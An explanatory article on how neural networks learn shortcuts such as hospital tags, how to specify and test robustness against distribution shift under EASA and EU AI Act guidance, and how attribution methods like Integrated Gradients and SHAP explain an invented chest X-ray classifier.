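# Using Global and Local Explainers to Check What a Neural Network Has Learned and How It Handles Changed Inputs

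## Why good test results do not show what a network has learned

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by a person. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on test examples not used in training. High accuracy shows that the network's answers mostly match the labels on examples of that kind, but not which properties of the examples led to those answers. Those properties determine whether the answers stay right when the examples change.

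### From an input to an answer

An image reaches a network as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. The next layer does the same to them, and so on until the last layer turns its activations into a score for each possible answer. For a network with a single intermediate layer, such as the one that LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse, the whole computation fits on one line:

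f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

Here x is the input, each of the p units has its own list of weights wⱼ, and aⱼ sets how far unit j moves the final score and in which direction. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on labelled examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at a time.

A feature is a property of the input that a model responds to, whether or not anyone has a name for it. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) defines a feature formally as any function that assigns a single number to each input. The activations inside a trained network form its feature space, where each input is a point and inputs that the network represents alike lie close together.

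Explainers are methods that describe which features a model uses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) divides them into local and global explainers. Local explainers explain a single decision. Some give each part of the input an attribution, a score for how much it contributed. Others construct a counterfactual, a minimally changed input that receives a different answer. Global explainers describe the model as a whole, for instance by measuring how sensitive its predictions of a class are to a concept such as "striped".

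### Shortcuts and changes in the data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but isn't a valid reason for it. The older name for relying on shortcuts is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes. Nothing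 in the training data marks shape as the right answer. People bring that expectation with them, which is why Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder".

Moving the shapes produced a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Some shifts are expected variation, such as changes in lighting, scanner type or wording, which people can list in advance and give a range. Unexpected variation is anything nobody listed, including new kinds of object, rare combinations and deliberate attacks.

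In the standard test, developers collect one body of data and split it at random into parts for training, choosing settings and final testing. This protects against memorisation, since a network that had only stored its training images would fail on the held-out ones. But the random split also leaves the same accidental patterns in every part. If 98% of the sick patients in the collection carry a hospital's tag, then about 98% of the sick patients in the test set carry it too. Delzer and Bender point out that a network relying on such a shortcut can therefore pass both model selection and the final test, because developers also choose between candidate models using data on which the shortcut works.

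### An invented classifier

The following example is invented, and small enough to work out by hand. A classifier must decide whether a chest image shows a disease. It receives two numbers. L runs from 0 to 3 and measures the visible evidence of disease. T is 1 if the image carries a certain hospital's tag and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes

z = L + 3T − 2

and answers "diseased" when z is above 0. The tagged images come from a hospital that treats mostly sick patients, so a test set of 100 images looks like this:

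| Group | Images | L | T | z | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tagged | 49 | 1 | 1 | 2 | diseased | yes |
| Healthy, untagged | 49 | 0 | 0 | −2 | healthy | yes |
| Diseased, untagged | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | healthy | no |
| Healthy, tagged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | diseased | no |

The classifier gets 98 of 100 images right, an accuracy of 98%. If each of the four groups counts equally, accuracy falls to 50%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on whichever group fares worst, is 0. (One image is of course far too few to estimate a group's accuracy in practice.)

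The classifier partly responds to the disease. An untagged image with L = 3 scores 1 and is classified correctly, so a tester who tried only severe untagged cases would see nothing wrong. But when T = 1, the score can never fall below 1, so the classifier diagnoses the disease in every healthy patient whose image has a tag. The two errors in the table are the only sign of this problem in the ordinary test, and another sample might show none. If 2% of images break the pattern, a new random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them.

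### Why training favours the easy feature

In this data, the rule "diseased whenever L is at least 1" would score 100%, which makes it a better predictor than the tag. It may seem odd that training would produce any other rule.

Paren, following earlier work, separates two qualities of features that help explain this. Predictivity is the share of examples in which a feature agrees with the label, which is 0.98 for the tag and 1.00 for the disease evidence. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. The printed tag is more available because it looks the same every time, whereas signs of disease are faint and varied. Networks tend to rely on more available features. Researchers call this simplicity bias, although they have not agreed on what makes a feature simple. Paren lists several rival definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary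 and the length of the shortest description.

Networks' preference for simple features can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images that each joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change their output, though one of the four architectures could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. In a second experiment, on synthetic numerical data, the simple feature predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time, while each of several more complex features always did. The networks still used the simple feature, and their accuracy stayed at about 95%.

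LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a result of this kind for the one-line network above. The label depends on whether two inputs differ (exclusive-or, or XOR), which neither input reveals alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. SGD learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, little error remains to drive further learning, and the XOR feature stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 on those where it disagrees, as with the invented classifier. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. However, the proof requires the disagreeing examples to become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of these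 examples is fixed, the network eventually learns XOR too, without forgetting the shortcut.

So the amount of data matters, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate how. They treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the labels. A rule p costs a fixed number of bits K(p) to write down, plus an average of D(p) extra bits per example for the labels that it predicts imperfectly. With N examples the total is K(p) + N · D(p), and a complex rule overtakes a simple one when

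N > (K_complex − K_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

For the invented data, a rule that uses only the tag wastes about 0.14 bits per image, and a rule that uses only L wastes none. If recognising the disease takes 1,000 more bits to describe than recognising the tag (a made-up figure), the switch comes at roughly 7,000 images. If only 0.2% of images broke the pattern instead of 2%, it would come at about 48,000.

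Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with added colours and watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Their experiments also show that more data can lead a network to rely on a shortcut if the shortcut is complicated but highly predictive. With a large set of watermarks that differed between data sources, for example, the networks relied on the digit's shape at moderate amounts of data but switched to the watermarks when they had more.

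Architecture also affects what a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a type that applies the same weights across the whole image, could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons. Paren compared Transformers, the design behind most language models, with plain layered networks on synthetic features. The Transformers did better with noisy labels but worse with complex features, and they often failed to learn a complex feature when easier ones were also present. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

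### Pneumonia and the hospital

All of that evidence comes from data that researchers built to contain a shortcut. The best-known case in real data is a pneumonia detector. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network with about seven million weights on NIH and Mount Sinai images, and never put images from the same patient in both the training set and the test set.

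The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on Indiana patients. Guessing gives 0.5. The network also did worse on each training hospital taken alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled figure was high largely because it included comparisons between patients from different hospitals, and 34.2% of Mount Sinai images had the pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

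Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. These heatmaps came from the hospital-identifying network, so they don't show that the pneumonia detector used the token, as later retellings often claim. The token was also not necessary for identifying the hospital. On average, 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty, so covering the corners would not have solved the problem.

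Zech and colleagues provide better evidence that the detectors relied on which hospital a patient came from. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied the pneumonia rate at each while holding the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so the ordinary test result improved as the network got worse at detecting pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, which makes its figures imprecise, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large for that to explain.

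Testing at another hospital catches this kind of shortcut but misses others. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains accompany the diagnosis at any hospital, and a network can use them as a shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.940 on images with drains but only 0.770 on images without them, which come from the patients who still need the diagnosis.

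Newer and larger models can still recognise which hospital an image came from. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 networks that convert microscope images of tissue into points in feature space for other programs to use. On its main benchmark, a simple comparison of neighbouring points identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. This does not prove that a given diagnosis depends on the hospital, but any classifier built on these networks could use that information as a shortcut.

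### Diagnoses from silence

Speech research offers an unusually direct check, because a recording contains stretches in which nobody speaks. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, applied it to five widely used clinical datasets. They cut out the silent parts with a speech detector, joined them together and trained classifiers on the result. For comparison they trained others on the full recordings and on the first second alone, which in most of the datasets usually holds no speech from the participant. Speakers in the test set never appeared in training. One version of the experiment fed the classifier with activations from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network, and gave these scores on the original audio:

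| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | First second | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech control) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of answers for a class that are right with the share of its members that the classifier finds. For dysarthria, silence gave slightly better scores than speech. UCLASS has no healthy speakers, so Jouaiti and Ma classified its recordings by where they were made instead, and silence again gave the best score. In the two Parkinson's datasets, silence scored lower than the full recording.

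TORGO has 15 speakers, and about three were in the test set, so one unusual voice or microphone could change the TORGO score a lot. In the depression data, about 76% of participants are not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score around 0.66. The silence and speech classifiers both scored 0.74, which may mostly show that neither had learned much. If a classifier succeeds on silence, the recordings must contain a cue outside the speech, but a classifier trained on full recordings might still use the speech. Jouaiti and Ma say they have not traced the cues to their source or shown that the cues account for all of the performance.

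They looked for the source in TORGO with a local explainer that computes Shapley values, a form of attribution. Of 88 standard acoustic measurements, it ranked loudness highest, but loudness could reflect the distance to the microphone as easily as the illness. When they set all recordings to the same overall loudness, other measurements ranked highest. The classifier for silent segments still scored 0.92, so loudness cannot have been the only cue in the silence.

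## Writing down what the model should use and what it must withstand

Before testing a model, its developers should write down which features they claim it uses, in which conditions it works and how often it may fail. For the invented classifier, the claim might be:

1. On chest X-rays of adults from hospitals A, B and C, the classifier recognises the disease by its visible signs.
2. Adding or removing a hospital tag changes the answer for at most 1% of images.
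3. The classifier gets at most 5% of images wrong in each of the four groups (diseased or healthy, tagged or untagged).

Nobody can observe item 1 directly, but a test can refute the other two. If either fails, item 1 is doubtful. Here both fail. Adding or removing the tag moves z by 3, which changes the answer for all 100 images in the test set, and the classifier gets every image wrong in two of the four groups. A developer who had claimed only "at least 95% accuracy" would have accepted this classifier, which scored 98%.

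The claim has to come first because people can find a reason for almost any result afterwards. If a heatmap highlights a patient's shoulder, someone will think of a medical explanation. In its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly advises developers to set their requirements for a dataset before choosing statistical tests of the data, so that they don't justify a choice they have already made.

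### Listing the features

A feature list sorts properties of the input into those that the model should use, may use and must not use. For a chest X-ray classifier it could start like this:

| Feature | Status | Reason | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signs in the lungs | Should use | The disease causes them | Radiologists |
| Signs of the patient's age | May use | Age affects the risk at any hospital, but does not show that the disease is present | Radiologists, epidemiologists |
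| Chest drain | Must not use | Doctors insert it after the diagnosis | Radiologists, ward staff |
| Marks of a portable scanner | Must not use | Staff use it for patients too ill to stand | Technicians |
| Hospital tag | Must not use | It depends on where the patient went | Technicians, data collectors |

For each feature, it helps to ask whether its link with the disease would hold at another hospital and whether an answer based on it would help the doctor. The chest drain's link with the disease would hold, but an answer based on the drain would not help the doctor.

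Some entries are debatable, such as the patient's hospital. Knowing the hospital improves the prediction if its patients are sicker, as they were at one hospital in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. But that link can change whenever a hospital changes its admissions. Doctors also know what kind of patients their hospital treats, and they would count the same fact twice if the classifier had already included it without their knowledge. Developers who want to use the local disease rate can supply it as a separate, declared input and update it.

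A list like this covers only features somebody can name. EASA concedes that nobody can specify every possible background in an image. A sensible default is to treat any unlisted feature found later as forbidden until an expert has reviewed it.

### Looking for shortcuts in the way the data was gathered

Radiologists can say what the disease looks like, but they may not know that one hospital cropped its images differently. To find such differences, the tester has to talk to the people who collected the data and follow an example from the patient to the training file, asking who chose the patient, which machine took the image, who labelled it, and how the software processed the file. At each step, the tester asks whether diseased and healthy cases went through the same procedure.

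The list of errors in EASA's concept paper is a useful starting point. Developers may have taken all their data from a single source, or used one camera during development and another in operation. Sampling can distort the data, and so can cleaning if people remove genuine values as outliers. Annotators also make mistakes, and if one team labels most of the positive cases, the model can learn to use that team's habits as a shortcut too.

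Where the collectors kept records, the tester can compare each recorded property with the label. In the invented data, the tag matches the label 98% of the time. The tester can then check whether a network can detect the property by training a second network to predict it from the input. Zech and colleagues did this when they showed that a network could identify the hospital from an X-ray. A property that passes both tests is a candidate shortcut, though the model under examination may not use it.

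Unrecorded properties are harder to find. Testers can train a classifier on parts of the input that should be uninformative, as Jouaiti and Ma did with silence. If it can still predict the label, they can ask the people who collected the data a more precise question. If every diseased patient had a tag and no healthy patient did, no analysis of labels could separate the tag from the disease. The developers would need new images of diseased patients without tags or healthy patients with them.

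### Turning the operating domain into test conditions

The operating domain is the written statement of the conditions in which the model is meant to work. EASA uses two such statements, the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain for its machine-learning part. The operational design domain is usually the same as the operational domain or narrower. For example, an aircraft may be cleared to fly in weather in which its camera-based landing aid is not meant to work. Occasionally the operational design domain covers a wider range of a condition, because training on somewhat more extreme conditions improves performance inside the limits. It also adds parameters that matter only to the model, such as the camera's contrast or blur from vibration.

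For the chest classifier, the expected variation might be:

| Parameter | Settings to test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, relative to standard | −20%, −10%, 0, +10%, +20% | 5 |
| Scanner model | four named models | 4 |
| Hospital | A, B, C | 3 |
| Patient's position | standing, lying | 2 |
| Tag | present, absent | 2 |
| Disease | present, absent | 2 |

These settings give 480 combinations. EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells like these and counting the examples in each to find the empty ones. Some cells may be impossible because the range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, a scanner built into a wall stand can't image a patient who is lying down. EASA wants experts in both the system and the model to review the parameters, their ranges and these dependencies.

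Few developers can fill 480 cells with enough images. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of settings at least once. Exposure and scanner need 5 × 4 = 20 combinations, and if these are chosen carefully, they also cover all the other pairs. They include a healthy patient with a tag and a diseased patient without one, the cases that a random sample of 100 might miss. A failure that requires three particular settings at once could still go undetected, and 20 images are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

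For unexpected variation, the tester makes a different kind of list, covering values outside each parameter's range and cases that break assumptions nobody thought to make into parameters, such as that the patient is an adult, that the image shows a chest, or that nobody has altered the file. Each entry also needs a required response, such as refusing to answer or passing the case to a person. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) similarly categorizes the data a model may receive in operation and considers how each category could affect the model and the system around it.

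The invented classifier cannot reject an input. If a fault sets L to 7, it computes z = 5 for an untagged image and outputs "diseased". A range check would stop that, but not a child's X-ray with L = 1. EASA therefore asks for monitoring of both the range and the distribution of inputs. It also asks for tests with inputs from outside the domain and with "adversarial" cases that do not come from the written requirements, because no list of unexpected inputs can be complete.

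### What official texts require

EASA's 2024 paper is non-binding guidance. It adds "learning assurance" to ordinary software development, meaning evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model. Developers must show that the model is stable under anticipated disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole operating domain, and robust in adverse conditions. They must also identify who needs explanations and choose global or local methods to provide them, for purposes such as finding remaining bias and showing the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explanation, so an explainer cannot replace it.

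*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use, and proposes a procedure for deriving the model's domain from the system's intended use.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a newer text, Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. Consultation on it closed on 12 August. EASA published a first proposal for separate, binding rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the proposal. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also suggested questions for national authorities to ask developers, including "What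 should the system not be used for?"

The University of York's AMLAS process (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021), which is not specific to aviation, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. Developers translate a safety requirement for the whole system into performance and robustness requirements for the model, and keep verification data separate from development data. Each stage contributes to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

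Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no numerical threshold. A compliance list in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes/no check for whether someone has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could pass this check even if the test results were bad.

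These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended Article 113, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A diagnostic classifier sold as a medical device would generally fall in the second group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the two dates from August 2026 and August 2027, and gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. Aviation is handled separately. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

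The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. One such property is local robustness, which Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, define as a guarantee that every input within a distance δ of a given input receives the same answer. When only one feature changes at a time, they call the property "sensitivity". For a healthy, untagged patient with L = 0, raising L by as much as 2 doesn't change the answer, but switching T from 0 to 1, its only possible change, does. A proof about L alone would not have revealed the problem. Such proofs also cover only small regions around individual examples, unless developers combine them with other techniques.

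### How many tests are enough

EASA leaves acceptable levels to the developer, and the AI Act's term "appropriate" has to be turned into a number. A usable acceptance criterion defines what counts as a failure, sets a maximum failure rate for a named group of inputs, and states how much confidence the evidence must provide.

One approach is to calculate from theory how far the error in operation could exceed the error in training. EASA asks for such a bound and gives this example, which holds with probability 1 − δ (here δ is a probability, not a distance):

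gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For rules that draw a straight line through a plot of L against T, d is 3. With δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 39 percentage points with 100 images and still about 5 with 10,000. EASA acknowledges that for large networks these bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. The alternative is a large separate test set.

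The arithmetic for a test set is simpler. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Tests, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
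| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. Passing all 300 doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the model fails at most 1% of the time, because that probability also depends on how plausible such a low failure rate was before testing. The same 1% bound takes 473 tests if the criterion allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. Developers need to decide how many failures to allow before they start testing.

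Rare groups take many more images to test if the images are chosen at random. Suppose a better classifier had got all 100 images in the invented test set right. We could say with 95% confidence that its overall failure rate was below 3%. But only two of the images break the link between tag and disease, and for images of that kind we could say only that the failure rate was below 78%. The perfect score would therefore be almost no evidence that the classifier had stopped using the tag. Since these images make up 2% of the data, finding 300 of them would take about 15,000 randomly chosen images, so it is usually easier to search for them specifically.

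A good overall result can't replace this work. A model that fails on every member of a group making up 0.5% of patients still has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests on randomly chosen patients. Testing many groups further raises the number of tests each group needs. With ten groups, each needs about 528 tests without a failure to give developers 95% confidence that all ten failure rates are below 1%.

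The tests must also be independent. If 300 images come from 30 patients, and each patient's images tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence may be worth only 30 tests, with a bound of 9.5%. Reusing the test set also weakens the evidence. If 20 candidate models each fail 1% of the time, with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes all 300 tests is 63%, and the developers would naturally pick that one. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, accept evaluating several models on the test set, but only under careful control. EASA warns that going back to change the data or the training after a test may mean collecting a new test set.

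Finally, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Suppose the 300 test images contain only tagged patients with the disease and untagged patients without it, with the same values of L as before. The original invented classifier gets them all right, so the bound is 1%. If it is then used at a hospital that tags every image and where 90% of patients are healthy, it labels every patient as diseased and is wrong 90% of the time. Testing another 2,700 images from the original source would have lowered the bound to 0.1%, but the error rate at the new hospital would still be 90%.

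## Explaining individual predictions

A test can show that a classifier fails at a new hospital without showing which feature caused the failures. Local explainers help find the cause by relating a prediction to parts of the input or to training examples. The tester still has to compare the result with the feature list because, as McDermid, Jia and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), explainers describe how a model arrives at a prediction but don't justify it.

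Some explainers only need to run the model on chosen inputs, so they work even when a supplier keeps the model's weights secret. Others need the weights, and one needs the training data.

| Explainer | Question | Needs | Choices that change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change if one input changes slightly? | Weights, one backward pass | Whether to multiply by the input |
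| Integrated Gradients | How much of the difference from a baseline's score is due to each input? | Weights, usually 20 to 300 backward passes | Baseline |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much does each feature add, averaged over all orders of adding them? | Many runs of the model | What replaces a removed feature |
| LIME | Which simple formula imitates the model near this input? | Often thousands of runs | Parts of the input, size of the neighbourhood |
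| Layer-wise relevance propagation | How does the score divide up when traced back through the layers? | Weights, one backward pass | Propagation rule |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would alter the answer? | A search using many runs | Measure of distance, permitted changes |
| Influence functions | Which training examples pushed the model towards this prediction? | Weights, training data, second derivatives | Approximations |

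### Gradients

The gradient for an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. A program can compute the gradients for all inputs together by working backwards from the output, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. In the invented classifier, z = L + 3T − 2, the gradient is 1 for the disease evidence L and 3 for the tag T for every image.

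Gradients depend on the input's units. If L ran from 0 to 300 instead of 0 to 3, its gradient would be 0.01 instead of 1. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value removes this problem and gives something closer to a contribution, but the contributions may not sum to the output. For example, if f = ab and a = b = 1, the gradient for a is b and the gradient for b is a, so each feature gets a contribution of 1. The contributions sum to 2, but the output is 1. Each feature is credited with the whole output because removing either one would reduce it to 0.

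Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Something similar can happen when a network is nearly certain of its answer. The evidence that made it certain can have a gradient close to zero.

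Even a correct gradient is easy to misread. Suppose a scanner adds a varying brightness E to the whole image, so that lungs with true brightness L show B = L + E, while an empty corner shows only E. A good network could recover L by computing B − E. The gradient would then be −1 for the corner and 1 for the lungs, equal in size even though the corner contains no sign of disease. A tester might mistake this correction for a shortcut. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, note that brain-imaging researchers consider gradients unsuitable for interpretation because their data contains distracting signals of this kind.

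### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's own method, Integrated Gradients, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of evidence, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the function that levels off, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. For f = ab with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a and b both equal α along the line, so each gradient averages ½ and each feature gets an attribution of ½.

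In both cases the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this always holds for ordinary networks, and call the property completeness. It can be used to check the arithmetic, because programs approximate the integral with an average over a number of points. Using 20 to 300 points usually brings the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is off, using more points corrects it.

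Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and has no signal of its own, such as a black image. A score near zero isn't enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from it would partly reflect the microscope.

A black baseline also has the drawback that black pixels get no credit, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for them. If a hospital tag were printed in black, every pixel of its lettering would score 0, even if the classifier used only the lettering.

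Attributions have revealed faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts the type of answer a question calls for. It attributed predictions to sensible phrases such as "how many", but it also attributed a yes/no prediction to the name "charles". In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The cause was an architectural flaw that made all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds contribute identically.

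### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model, start with no features known, add them one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, the sum covers every set S of features other than i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

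For f = ab at (1, 1), with 0 standing for an unknown feature, adding a first changes nothing, and adding b then raises the output by 1. If b is added first, adding a raises the output by 1 instead. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is therefore ½, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different explanations of the same prediction. Consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give ½ to each because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have been changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

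In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They showed that, for a given value function v, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the attributions plus a constant add up to the score, an absent feature has an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same.

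An exact calculation covers 2^M sets of features. That is about a million sets for 20 features and 563 trillion for an image cut into 49 regions. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving each set the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at those two points.

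### What replaces a removed feature

Lundberg and Lee's proof doesn't settle how to calculate v(S). Most networks can't accept an image with "T unknown", so something has to fill the gap. There are three common choices:

- **Baseline:** use a fixed value, such as 0.
- **Interventional (or marginal):** use values from many real examples, whatever the known features are, and average the scores.
- **Conditional:** do the same, but only with examples that match the known features.

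In the invented test set, L and T each average 0.5, and the average score is 0. For a linear model, the interventional value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so a tag's value is 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. The conditional values use the expected score given the features known so far. Of the 50 images with L = 1, 49 have a tag, so the expected score when only L = 1 is known is 1 + 3 × 0.98 − 2 = 1.94. When only T = 1 is known, it is 0.98 + 3 − 2 = 1.98. With both known, it is 2. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known gives conditional values of (1.94 + 0.02)/2 = 0.98 for L and (1.98 + 0.06)/2 = 1.02 for T.

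| Method | L = 1, T = 1: disease | L = 1, T = 1: tag | L = 3, T = 0: disease | L = 3, T = 0: tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley, interventional | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.98 | 1.02 | no data | no data |

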